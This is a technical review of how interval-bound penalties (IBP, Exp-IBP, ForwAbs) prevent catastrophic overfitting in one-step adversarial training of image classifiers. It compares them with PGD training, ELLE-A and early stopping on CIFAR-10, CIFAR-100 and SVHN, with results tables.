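The output widths that IBP computes depend on the image. If the pixel values are 0.5 and 0.3, and the layer adds the constants 0 and −1.3 to the two neurons, their intervals are [−0.4, 0.6] and [−0.7, −0.3]. The ReLUs cut the first to [0, 0.6] and set the second to zero, so each output has a width of only 0.6. If the constants are large enough to keep both ReLUs on, IBP gives the same widths as ForwAbs, which are larger than the true widths.

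| Method and case | Output 1 | Output 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForwAbs, any image | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| IBP, both ReLUs always on | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| True width, both ReLUs always on | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| IBP, the image above | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

ForwAbs therefore depends on the weights and the radius ε but not on the individual image, except through batch normalisation, where De Palma and colleagues use the statistics of the current attacked batch. It is proportional to ε, so doubling ε has the same effect as doubling λ.

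This makes ForwAbs closely resemble ℓ1 regularisation, which adds the absolute values of all the weights (12 in total in the example) to the loss. But ℓ1 regularisation pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, while ForwAbs pushes harder on a weight that receives a wide interval or feeds into large weights in later layers. Shrinking one of the first neuron's outgoing weights by 0.1 lowers the ForwAbs total by 0.1, while shrinking one of its incoming weights by 0.1 lowers it by 0.04. ForwAbs also multiplies weights across layers, so halving every weight divides its total by 4 in this network and by about 260,000 in a plain network with 18 layers, whereas the ℓ1 penalty only halves.

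De Palma and colleagues compared ForwAbs with ℓ1 regularisation on PreActResNet18, trained with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, choosing the coefficients to make the IBP loss as small as possible. ForwAbs reduced the loss to roughly the level that MTL-IBP reached (9.89). Strong ℓ1 regularisation, with a coefficient of 0.04, had no comparable effect, and larger coefficients caused numerical errors or useless networks. Smaller weights overall evidently do not fully explain the small bounds that ForwAbs produces. The experiment measured only the bounds, so it does not show whether ℓ1 regularisation could prevent catastrophic overfitting.

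### Bounds with plain FGSM

Training with FGSM without noise is more prone to catastrophic overfitting than training with any other one-step attack, so De Palma and colleagues used it as a first test. They trained PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, a common schedule in work on one-step attacks. At 8/255, the network trained with FGSM alone lost nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks about halfway through training. At 24/255, it had none by epoch 3, although its training accuracy under FGSM was high.

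Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii. MTL-IBP and ForwAbs ended with similar IBP losses and preserved more robustness than Exp-IBP at 8/255. Exp-IBP prevented the collapse only when it made the bounds so small that IBP could certify a noticeable share of the images. This reduced its robustness at 8/255, but at 24/255 it was the most robust of the three.

Exp-IBP may need such small bounds because it puts less weight on the IBP loss when the attack fails. The penalty therefore weakens just as a collapse begins, so it has to keep the network far from collapse beforehand.

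To select these runs, De Palma and colleagues tried a series of coefficients, measured the results on the CIFAR-10 test images, and plotted the successful run with the smallest coefficient for each method. The results show that all three methods can stop a collapse, but they are little evidence of how often the methods would do so with a coefficient chosen in advance. The accuracies may also be somewhat too high.

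A similar experiment replaced the ReLUs with SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU. At 24/255, all three methods again stopped FGSM from collapsing on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ForwAbs argument applies unchanged because SoftPlus, like ReLU, never moves two numbers further apart.

### Bounds with N-FGSM

Few people would choose plain FGSM today, since the noise in N-FGSM adds almost no computation and prevents many collapses by itself. It is therefore more useful to test what a bound adds to N-FGSM at radii where noise alone does not prevent collapse. De Palma and colleagues did this with the noise levels of de Jorge and colleagues. They kept PreActResNet18 and the short schedule, with 30 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 15 on SVHN.

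This time they chose the coefficients on validation images. They tuned each method for the largest radius, 24/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 12/255 on SVHN, then retrained with the same coefficient at every radius. On CIFAR-10 they compared coefficients by AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, tuning with one training run per coefficient predicted the final results poorly, so they averaged accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack over five runs and ruled out coefficients that led to a clear collapse.

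On CIFAR-10, all three methods prevented the collapse and were much more robust than N-FGSM alone at 20/255 and 24/255. At 24/255, Exp-IBP averaged 13.67% AutoAttack accuracy and ForwAbs 12.92%. From 20/255 upwards, the share of images IBP could certify after Exp-IBP training was about equal to N-FGSM's average AutoAttack accuracy. At 12/255, where N-FGSM works well without help, adding the bounds greatly reduced robustness.

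The results on CIFAR-100 were less favourable. The methods again prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above, as the much smaller variation between runs shows. But below 24/255 their average robustness was far lower than that of N-FGSM, even at 20/255, where some N-FGSM runs failed. A bound strong enough for the largest radius thus reduced average robustness at 20/255 more than the occasional collapse did.

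N-FGSM never suffered catastrophic overfitting on SVHN with this short schedule, so the SVHN experiments test only whether adding a bound does harm. ForwAbs gave small but consistent gains, and Exp-IBP made almost no difference. Adding MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, and De Palma and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments.

They blame the sensitivity of the MTL-IBP loss in deep networks, where an α small enough to handle the huge IBP losses early in training has almost no effect later. The chosen α was 2.75×10⁻¹⁵, so even an IBP loss of a billion would add less than 0.00001 to the training loss. This explains why MTL-IBP failed to keep the bounds small. It is less clear why the result was worse than with no bound at all. The large early updates are only one possible reason.

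Some of the benefit on CIFAR-10 could also come from the initialisation. De Palma and colleagues started the networks trained with bounds from the small-bound initialisation of Shi and colleagues, but in the PreActResNet18 comparisons they started the N-FGSM networks from the standard one, so the two groups differ in more than the penalty.

The tiny coefficients for ForwAbs make this worth checking. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, plain FGSM needed a λ of 4×10⁻¹⁶, the smallest successful value tried, while the λ selected for N-FGSM was 2×10⁻²⁴. In separate runs at 20/255, even much smaller values showed no collapse. Something besides the penalty clearly helped keep those runs stable, and luck may have played a part.

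The CNN-7 experiments with the long schedule give a cleaner comparison because every method used the same initialisation. N-FGSM collapsed at 16/255 and 24/255, while ForwAbs and Exp-IBP did not, so the penalties themselves prevent collapse on that network. For PreActResNet18, running N-FGSM with the small-bound initialisation and no penalty would show how much of the effect comes from the penalties.

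### Comparison with ELLE

De Palma and colleagues also compared the bounds with ELLE-A, the adaptive version of ELLE's penalty on loss curvature. They used N-FGSM as the attack and tuned ELLE-A in the same way as the bounds. ELLE-A prevented catastrophic overfitting in every setting.

| Dataset | AutoAttack accuracy compared with ELLE-A |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All three bound methods match or beat it from 20/255 upwards; ForwAbs is at least competitive at every radius |
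| CIFAR-100 | All three are clearly worse at every radius |
| SVHN | Exp-IBP and ForwAbs are similar to it; MTL-IBP fails at 12/255 |

De Palma and colleagues suggest that PreActResNet18 may lack the capacity to both keep its bounds small on CIFAR-100 and stay robust. A difference between the penalties supports this. ELLE allows a steep rise in the loss if it is linear, whereas penalizing the interval bounds also discourages steepness. A network that has to distinguish 100 classes may need its scores to change quickly between similar images, which a penalty on bound width discourages.

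ELLE-A also reduced clean accuracy less on average, except on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, where ForwAbs reduced it less, and on SVHN, where MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP did. But ELLE-A can lower clean accuracy too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues added it to N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, also with PreActResNet18. Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Training method | 16/255 | 26/255 |
|---|---|---|
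| N-FGSM | 20.59 / 61.24 | 10.96 / 37.73 |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 20.48 / 61.21 | 12.03 / 26.77 |

At 16/255, where N-FGSM had not collapsed, ELLE-A made almost no difference. At 26/255, it raised robustness by one point but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. ELLE-A helped much more on the wider network on which N-FGSM had collapsed, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22% and clean accuracy from 27.96% to 33.50%.

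De Palma and colleagues tested their penalties only on 32×32-pixel images, but ELLE-A has also been tested on the larger images of ImageNet. At 8/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised ImageNet accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 13.32% to 14.58%, a gain only about as large as the variation between runs.

### Comparison with early stopping

A simpler remedy is to let N-FGSM collapse and keep an earlier version of the network. To test this, De Palma and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and, after every epoch, measured the network's accuracy on them under a 50-step PGD attack. They then ran AutoAttack on the final network and on the version with the best PGD accuracy. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent on the same images, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

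| Setting and method | Final network | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20/255: N-FGSM | 10.34 ± 5.43 | 12.80 ± 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255: Exp-IBP | 15.88 ± 1.39 | 15.42 ± 2.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 20/255: ForwAbs | 14.22 ± 1.68 | 14.96 ± 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255: N-FGSM | 2.20 ± 2.29 | 4.34 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255: Exp-IBP | 3.74 ± 1.01 | 3.92 ± 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 24/255: ForwAbs | 4.14 ± 0.80 | 4.08 ± 0.78 |

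The final network trained with a bound, which needs no checks during training, is naturally compared with the best version from N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP leads by about three points, and the confidence intervals barely overlap. ForwAbs leads by 1.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with five runs.

On CIFAR-100, N-FGSM with early stopping has the highest average, so the bounds offer no advantage in robustness there. De Palma and colleagues think that tuning with early stopping in mind would probably change this result, but they did not try it. No method gets above 5% at this radius, and the differences are well under one percentage point.

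The ForwAbs results also show that a coefficient tuned for one setup can fail in a similar one. The new runs changed only the radius and the split between training and validation images, but they showed signs of collapse with the coefficient selected for CIFAR-10 in the main experiments. De Palma and colleagues had to raise it a hundredfold.

Early stopping also has drawbacks. A 50-step attack on 1,000 images takes 50,000 gradient computations, about half as many as an epoch of N-FGSM training on the other 49,000 images. A much weaker attack needs less computation but can miss the collapse. When Pan tested a collapsing network with a three-step attack, the network's measured accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke it. The collapse took only about 75 batches, so a check once per epoch usually comes too late to do anything but return to an earlier version of the network.

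Pan's own remedy uses the same checks and resets the weights to their running average, which lets training continue. Pan reports results for it only at 8/255, whereas De Palma and colleagues saw the greatest benefit from bounds on CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and above. Nobody has compared the two remedies directly.

### Tuning for each radius

The heavy losses at smaller radii arise partly because De Palma and colleagues reused coefficients they had tuned for the largest radius. They point out that setting α or λ to zero gives plain N-FGSM. Someone who tunes the coefficient for each radius and includes zero among the options should therefore do no worse than N-FGSM, apart from tuning mistakes. Bounds therefore need not reduce robustness at small radii, though they add nothing where the best coefficient is zero.

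De Palma and colleagues varied both coefficients on PreActResNet18 at 20/255. On CIFAR-10, some values reduced the collapse with little loss of clean accuracy, but the values that gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy lowered clean accuracy considerably more. On CIFAR-100, low values made the network less robust than N-FGSM alone, while higher ones made it more robust on average. Better coefficients could therefore have avoided the loss at 20/255 in the main experiment. However, these measurements come from test images, so they don't show that tuning on validation images would find such coefficients.

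The benefit on CIFAR-100 is also measured against an N-FGSM average that includes collapsed runs. Early stopping removed this benefit at 24/255, the radius for which De Palma and colleagues had tuned the coefficients, and it might do the same at 20/255.

For smaller radii, the best evidence comes from CNN-7. With separate tuning at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached 38.44% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 37.76% for N-FGSM, but its clean accuracy was one point lower. The selected α was 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.5 used in earlier work to maximise certified accuracy at this radius. Certified training's poor reputation probably comes partly from networks tuned for certified accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still describes certified training as less robust to attacks and less accurate on clean images than adversarial training. No separately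 tuned result is available for PreActResNet18 at 12/255, where the bounds did so much damage on CIFAR-10.

λ is also hard to tune. The selected values ranged from 2×10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to 2×10⁻⁸ for CNN-5. De Palma and colleagues first searched only large values for CNN-5 and chose 20, which gave low robustness at every radius. They found a much better value only because a tiny λ had worked on CNN-7. A new network or dataset may need a search over many powers of ten, with several runs per value and a strong attack to evaluate each one.

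Tuning for AutoAttack accuracy alone favours strong penalties, regardless of their effect on clean accuracy. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for both would give more balanced networks. The Pareto fronts proposed in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* would suit this problem well.

At 8/255, there is little reason to use interval bounds. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that NuAT, a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on nearby images, reaches 50.10% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 without them. Bounds are more useful at 20/255 and above, but it is less certain that a classifier should be robust to changes that large, because they might alter what an image shows. Abad Rocamora and colleagues inspected attacked images at large radii and found none that would clearly change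 a person's answer, but they cite other work in which large perturbations of low-contrast images did.

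## Certified training against PGD-5 and PGD-10 on the same networks

A bound that keeps one-step training from failing is more useful if the resulting network can also compete with multi-step training. Published results rarely show whether it can, because studies of certified training and adversarial training use different networks and schedules. De Palma and colleagues trained both kinds of network under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, training with interval bounds outperformed PGD-5 at large radii, and pure IBP training outperformed even PGD-10 at 24/255, though with very low clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PGD did better at the only radius where they ran the full comparison.

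### The set-up

The main comparison uses CNN-7 and a 160-epoch schedule from work on certified training. Every method starts from the small-bound initialisation of Shi and colleagues and spends one epoch on unaltered images. The training radius then rises from zero to its target over 80 epochs. Exp-IBP and pure IBP also use the penalties of Shi and colleagues during this phase. De Palma and colleagues trained five networks per method and evaluated each one with AutoAttack.

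They chose α for Exp-IBP and λ for ForwAbs by AutoAttack accuracy on held-out training images. They tuned separately at 8/255 and 24/255, and reused the 24/255 values at 16/255 to save computation. The selected α was 0.005 at 8/255 and 0.75 at 24/255, so Exp-IBP is N-FGSM training with a light penalty on the bounds at 8/255, while the bound dominates the loss at 24/255. Setting α = 1 gives pure IBP training, which runs no attack.

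The PGD baselines take steps of a quarter of the radius ε, which puts PGD-5 at a disadvantage. Its five steps can move a pixel by at most 1.25ε, but the attack starts at a random point in the box, so the far edge may be almost 2ε away. If the gradient always pushes a pixel in the same direction, the pixel's distance to the edge in that direction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2ε, so it stops short in 37.5% of cases. PGD-10 can cross the whole box, so it is the more meaningful baseline.

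### CNN-7 on CIFAR-10

Each cell gives AutoAttack accuracy, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 40.14 / 77.07 | 21.13 / 58.44 | 15.14 / 39.99 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 / 79.81 | 18.19 / 64.07 | 11.47 / 49.31 |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 / 77.28 | 7.13 / 62.38 | 0.23 / 57.46 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 / 76.30 | 20.72 / 31.30 | 14.79 / 23.03 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 / 74.26 | 17.61 / 46.54 | 14.39 / 30.15 |
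| IBP | 29.43 / 39.37 | 21.72 / 31.65 | 16.73 / 23.51 |

At 8/255, PGD-10 is clearly the most robust. Exp-IBP beats PGD-5 by 1.1 points, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. But N-FGSM matches PGD-5 without any bound, so the bound accounts for only about 0.7 points of that lead. Pure IBP is almost 11 points less robust than PGD-10 and has about half its clean accuracy.

At 16/255, IBP has the highest average robustness (21.72 ± 0.68), but its interval overlaps with that of PGD-10 (21.13 ± 0.60), so the two are tied. Exp-IBP varies more between runs (20.72 ± 1.54) and also ties with PGD-10. IBP and Exp-IBP have much lower clean accuracy than PGD-10, at about 31% compared with 58%.

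At 24/255, IBP leads PGD-10 by 1.6 points, and the intervals do not overlap (16.73 ± 0.43 and 15.14 ± 0.46). The lead does not depend on the choice of attack, because IBP certifies 16.56% of the test images for the IBP-trained networks, while the 15.14% for PGD-10 is only an upper estimate.

### What the lead at 24/255 is worth

A network that assigns every CIFAR-10 test image to the same class is right on 10% of them, and no perturbation can change its prediction. Its clean, AutoAttack and certified accuracy are therefore all 10% at any radius. At 24/255, PGD-5 exceeds this baseline by 1.5 points of robust accuracy, PGD-10 by 5.1 and IBP by 6.7.

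The IBP networks come close to giving such a constant answer. Their average IBP loss is 2.22, which corresponds to a probability of about 11% for the correct class. A network that gives all ten classes equal scores has a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to 10%. The IBP networks can still produce certificates because the correct class only has to score highest, by any margin.

On the 10,000 test images, choosing IBP over PGD-10 gains about 159 correct answers under attack and loses about 1,648 on unaltered images. Suppose that a share p of the images a classifier meets have been attacked at full strength. IBP then gives more correct answers overall only if

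1.59p > 16.48(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 91%. At 16/255, even if IBP's small lead is real, p would have to be about 98%. A system that sees almost nothing but attacks might meet this condition, but the IBP network would still misclassify 83% of the attacked images. This is hardly a useful win, although PGD-10 does not produce a usable classifier at 24/255 either, with 40% clean accuracy and 15% under attack.

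The radius is also open to question, because perturbations this large may change what an image shows. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, already count 16/255 on CIFAR-10 as large. If a perturbation makes a cat look like a dog, a network that still labels the image "cat" is wrong, but AutoAttack accuracy and certified accuracy both count the label as correct. IBP catches up with PGD-10 only at radii where this problem may arise, and it is far behind at the standard radius of 8/255.

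A method that never runs an attack produced networks that withstand strong attacks slightly better than networks trained on ten-step attacks. Tight bounds and robustness to attacks are therefore compatible at this radius, at least on a plain network with ten classes. The networks trained without attacks have lower clean accuracy, but De Palma and colleagues ignored clean accuracy when tuning. They expect that a criterion that includes it would give better trade-offs.

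### Weak spots in the baselines

De Palma and colleagues' IBP result at 8/255 looks too low. They measured only 29.43% accuracy even under AutoAttack, whereas Shi and colleagues had reported 34.97% certified accuracy with the same type of network and number of epochs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports that retraining Shi and colleagues' configuration gave 48.04% clean accuracy and 36.93% accuracy under attack.

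Better IBP training would thus recover several points at 8/255, but too few to match PGD-10. At 24/255, it might increase IBP's lead or recover some clean accuracy. One promising change is to add the loss on unaltered images back to the objective, which helped in the same study's joint search at smaller radii.

The PGD networks were less robust at 24/255 after the long schedule. CNN-7 reached 16.03% AutoAttack accuracy with PGD-10 and 13.29% with PGD-5 after 30 epochs, compared with 15.14% and 11.47% after 160. A likely cause is robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. The long schedule also used a tenth of the weight decay, which shrinks the weights and which researchers commonly use against this problem. The schedules differ in optimiser and initialisation too, so the number of epochs may not be the only cause.

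When each method uses its better schedule, IBP's lead over PGD-10 at 24/255 shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.7, and the confidence intervals overlap. More attack steps could close the rest of the gap, since going from five to ten added 3.7 points on the long schedule and the comparison stops at ten. The evidence suggests that IBP can match PGD-10 at this radius, but it doesn't show that IBP beats multi-step training in general.

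Weak baselines also explain some earlier reports that certified training beats PGD at 8/255. In CTBench, CNN-7 networks trained with SABR and MTL-IBP had 36.11% and 36.02% accuracy under attack, against 35.93% for PGD-10 with three restarts. These differences are tiny. The figures also come from different attacks, those inside a verifier for the certified methods and AutoAttack for PGD. More importantly, De Palma and colleagues reached 37.76% on the same type of network with N-FGSM and 40.14% with PGD-10.

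They attribute the difference partly to regularisation, since CTBench used an ℓ1 penalty for its PGD networks and they used weight decay. That can't be the whole explanation, because De Palma later trained a CNN-7 with PGD-10 and an ℓ1 penalty that had 41.62% AutoAttack accuracy and 78.16% clean accuracy. De Palma then trained a certified network with CC-IBP while also teaching it to imitate the PGD-10 network's internal features. The certified network had 36.80% AutoAttack accuracy and 55.13% clean accuracy. This is a single pair of networks, but it agrees with the main comparison, in which a well-trained PGD-10 network is several points more robust at 8/255 than a network trained for certificates.

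### What a stronger attack still adds

At 16/255 and 24/255, Exp-IBP has a lower average AutoAttack accuracy than pure IBP. Its loss differs from pure IBP's only by including an attack, N-FGSM, so adding the attack seems to have made the networks less robust. To see whether N-FGSM was too weak, De Palma and colleagues replaced it with PGD-5 at 24/255 and kept α at 0.75.

| Training method, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
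|---|---|---|
| Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 14.79 ± 1.61 | 23.03 ± 4.97 |
| Exp-IBP with PGD-5 | 16.45 ± 1.32 | 27.32 ± 2.94 |
| IBP, no attack | 16.73 ± 0.43 | 23.51 ± 2.63 |
| PGD-5, no bound | 11.47 ± 0.29 | 49.31 ± 0.37 |

The stronger attack raises both averages, by 1.7 and 4.3 points. With it, Exp-IBP matches pure IBP in robustness and exceeds it by almost four points in clean accuracy. The intervals overlap in each of these comparisons, so five runs are too few to be sure of any of them. The comparison with PGD-5 alone is much clearer. Adding the bound raises robustness by five points and lowers clean accuracy by 22 points.

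De Palma and colleagues conclude that a multi-step attack is useful alongside a bound when one-step attacks systematically fail. N-FGSM does fail here when used alone, with 0.23% AutoAttack accuracy. But it can also leave the box, while PGD-5 stays inside it, so some of the improvement may come from training on permitted images rather than from taking more steps. Training Exp-IBP with RS-FGSM, a one-step attack that stays inside the box, would help separate these effects.

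### Why shallower networks favour the bounds

De Palma and colleagues also compared three networks on CIFAR-10 with the 30-epoch schedule. They tuned one coefficient per method and network at 24/255. CNN-5 has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent at 24/255, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Network | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
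|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 13.67 ± 1.30 | 12.92 ± 0.34 | 12.39 ± 0.96 | 15.83 ± 1.05 |
| CNN-7 | 14.50 ± 0.81 | 14.98 ± 0.37 | 13.29 ± 0.37 | 16.03 ± 0.52 |
| CNN-5 | 15.26 ± 0.35 | 14.36 ± 0.32 | 12.94 ± 0.23 | 15.28 ± 0.58 |

PGD-10's lead over Exp-IBP falls from 2.2 points on PreActResNet18 to 1.5 on CNN-7 and almost zero on CNN-5. From CNN-7 to CNN-5, Exp-IBP improves and PGD-10 gets worse by about the same amount. PGD-10 on CNN-7 still has the highest robustness in this table.

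On both plain networks, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs beat PGD-5 at 20/255 and above. At those radii, the Exp-IBP networks' certified accuracy under IBP was at least as high as the PGD-5 networks' accuracy under AutoAttack. ForwAbs also kept its robustness at smaller radii, even though its coefficient was tuned for 24/255.

N-FGSM did not suffer catastrophic overfitting on CNN-5, yet Exp-IBP was significantly more robust at 24/255, which shows that a bound can do more than prevent catastrophic overfitting. On CNN-7, N-FGSM did overfit catastrophically, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from preventing that and how much from the tighter bounds.

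A deeper network must be less sensitive to changes in the image to satisfy the bound, because IBP's error multiplies from layer to layer. Suppose every layer after the first makes the bounds three times too wide. The final bounds are then 3⁴ = 81 times too wide in a five-layer network and 3⁶ = 729 times too wide in a seven-layer one. If this factor stayed the same, the seven-layer network's outputs would have to be one-ninth as sensitive to changes in the image for its bounds to be equally small.

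This fits the IBP losses of the untrained networks, which rise steeply with depth. It also fits the α values that tuning selected for Exp-IBP, which were 0.02 for PreActResNet18, 0.2 for CNN-7 and 0.4 for CNN-5. Shallower networks gained AutoAttack accuracy from more weight on the bound. However, PreActResNet18 also has shortcut connections, so only the comparison between CNN-7 and CNN-5 comes close to isolating the effect of depth.

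### The failure on CIFAR-100

De Palma and colleagues ran the long schedule on CIFAR-100 only at 24/255, again with CNN-7.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 6.15 | 23.56 |
| PGD-5 | 5.52 | 28.53 |
| ForwAbs | 4.31 | 16.85 |
| IBP | 3.78 | 7.29 |
| Exp-IBP | 3.25 | 6.85 |
| N-FGSM | 0.02 | 29.07 |

Here both PGD methods have higher clean accuracy and robustness than every method that uses a bound. The differences in robustness are small in absolute terms but well outside the confidence intervals. The bounds still keep N-FGSM from collapsing. ForwAbs, the loosest of the three constraints, works best, with more than twice the clean accuracy of IBP.

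None of the changes that helped on CIFAR-10 reversed this result. On the short schedule, the bounds gave better trade-offs with CNN-7 and CNN-5 than with PreActResNet18, but Exp-IBP and ForwAbs still did not improve on the multi-step methods. Using PGD-5 inside Exp-IBP did not help either. At 20/255, CNN-7 trained with N-FGSM did not collapse and was about as robust as with PGD-5. Adding Exp-IBP or ForwAbs did not improve it at any coefficient tried. Tuning on the short schedule selected an α of 0.002 for both plain networks, which leaves the bound almost unused, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10.

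De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, which they say worsens the trade-off between certified robustness and robustness to attacks. One possible reason is that the IBP loss takes the upper limit for each wrong class separately and adds up their contributions, as if a single perturbation could push every wrong class to its limit at once. The sum has nine terms on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100.

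For example, suppose the upper limit on every wrong class's score is 2 below the correct class's score. The loss is then ln(1 + 9e⁻²), or about 0.8, with ten classes, and ln(1 + 99e⁻²), or about 2.7, with a hundred. To reduce the second loss to 0.8, the network would have to lower every limit to about 4.4 below the correct class's score. The adversarial loss also sums over 99 wrong classes, but it uses their scores on one actual image, and those scores can all be at their worst only if the same perturbation maximises all of them.

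CIFAR-100 has more classes than CIFAR-10 but the same number of training images (50,000), so it has only 500 images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. A network with few examples of each class may struggle to learn features that are both robust and easy to bound. Training on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class would show how much of the failure comes from the shortage of examples.

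## Where adversarial training stays ahead

CIFAR-10 at 24/255, where IBP caught up with PGD-10, is unusual. At the smaller radii that most research uses, adversarial training usually produces networks that resist attacks better than those from certified training and classify many more unaltered images correctly. This lead doesn't show in some published comparisons because their adversarially trained networks are weak. Recent certified training methods narrow the gap by having the network learn from an adversarially trained one.

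### Two opposite reports

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) reported that IBP training was competitive with PGD training across a wide range of radii. Both methods were used to train three plain convolutional networks, the largest with 17 million parameters, which were then tested with 200 PGD steps from ten random starts. *How Robust Accuracy Suffers from Certified Training with Convex Relaxations* (De Bartolomeis et al., 2023) reported that certified training did worse than adversarial training on most tasks.

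The attack used for testing probably doesn't explain IBP's good results in 2018. PGD can miss errors. Gowal and colleagues found a handwritten eight that the network still classified correctly after all ten runs of their attack at radius 0.1, although an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify it as a two. But missed errors mainly inflate the results of PGD-trained networks, because the proofs for IBP-trained networks leave little room for such errors.

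A weak PGD baseline is a likelier explanation, at least at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the test images at that radius, so at least that share withstands any attack within it. Later improvements to IBP training did not raise certified accuracy by much, and the IBP network in CTBench had 35.48% accuracy under attack. IBP would therefore match PGD training at this radius only if the PGD network scored about 35%. Mądry and colleagues had already reported 45.80% for PGD training in 2017, though with a different network.

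### Accuracy under attack in CTBench

Mao and colleagues included two adversarial methods in CTBench, PGD and EDAC. EDAC (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) is meant to make robustness carry over better to new images. It makes a trial update to the weights before the real one, so that the attack produces images the network is less certain about. Each cell below gives accuracy under attack, then clean accuracy, in percent. The last column shows the certified method with the highest accuracy under attack.

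| Setting | PGD | EDAC | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 / 99.47 | 98.95 / 99.58 | TAPS: 98.58 / 99.16 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 / 99.43 | 95.02 / 99.51 | TAPS: 94.66 / 98.56 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 / 88.67 | 72.42 / 89.18 | MTL-IBP: 67.69 / 78.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93 / 78.71 | 42.48 / 78.95 | SABR: 36.11 / 52.71 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 / 46.78 | 33.16 / 46.79 | MTL-IBP: 28.49 / 35.97 |

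On MNIST, certified and adversarial training are within about a point of each other, and certified training also provides robustness proofs, so there is little reason to prefer adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, PGD training leads by 4.7 points under attack and by about ten on unaltered images.

At 8/255, SABR classifies 18 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than PGD under attack, but 2,600 fewer without an attack. EDAC, a better adversarial training method than PGD, has the same clean accuracy as PGD and beats SABR by more than six percentage points under attack.

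Under the default settings of Mao and colleagues, the PGD network for TinyImageNet is trained with a single-step attack from three random starts, and it still beats every certified method. De Palma later trained the same type of network with ten-step PGD and got 34.17% AutoAttack accuracy, only a point higher. At a radius this small, the loss is apparently close enough to linear for one step to suffice without any bound.

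Certified training can also do better in this comparison. The MTL-IBP network from the joint search by Kaulen and colleagues had 30.67% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. Its accuracy under attack is at least that high, so it is at most 3.5 points behind De Palma's PGD network.

Neither approach has a clear lead on images damaged in ordinary ways. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that were not in the training data. Certified training did better when only the outlines of a digit remained, and adversarial training did better when stripes covered the digit. Both failed when the brightness changed. A change in brightness can move every pixel much further than the radius allows, so robustness within that radius helps little.

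### How much the baseline matters

PGD's 35.93% at 8/255 is a poor result for this network, lower than what De Palma and colleagues got with N-FGSM and weight decay. The table gives results, in percent, for CNN-7 trained with attacks alone.

| Training method | Source | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Mao and colleagues | 240 | 35.93 | 78.71 |
| N-FGSM | De Palma and colleagues | 160 | 37.76 | 77.28 |
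| PGD-10 | De Palma and colleagues | 160 | 40.14 | 77.07 |
| PGD-10 | De Palma | 30 | 41.62 | 78.16 |
| PGD | Melis and colleagues | 30 | 42.55 | 76.14 |
| EDAC | Mao and colleagues | 240 | 42.48 | 78.95 |
| EDAC | Melis and colleagues | 30 | 41.99 | 73.55 |

The largest gap between two PGD networks is 6.6 points, between CTBench's and the one trained for *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). This gap is larger than most of the differences that researchers attribute to training methods.

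Mao and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a low learning rate for 240 epochs, raising the radius over 120 of them. They applied no weight decay, and their ℓ1 penalty for PGD was the smallest on their list. Melis and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum for 30 epochs, raising the learning rate to 0.2 over the first half and lowering it to zero over the second. They took this schedule from De Palma, whose ℓ1 penalty was five times as large as CTBench's.

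Robust overfitting over 240 epochs with little regularisation probably explains much of the difference, but the two recipes differ in several ways and nobody has separated their effects. The recipe matters less at smaller radii. De Palma's PGD-10 network had 73.26% AutoAttack accuracy at 2/255, less than one percentage point above CTBench's.

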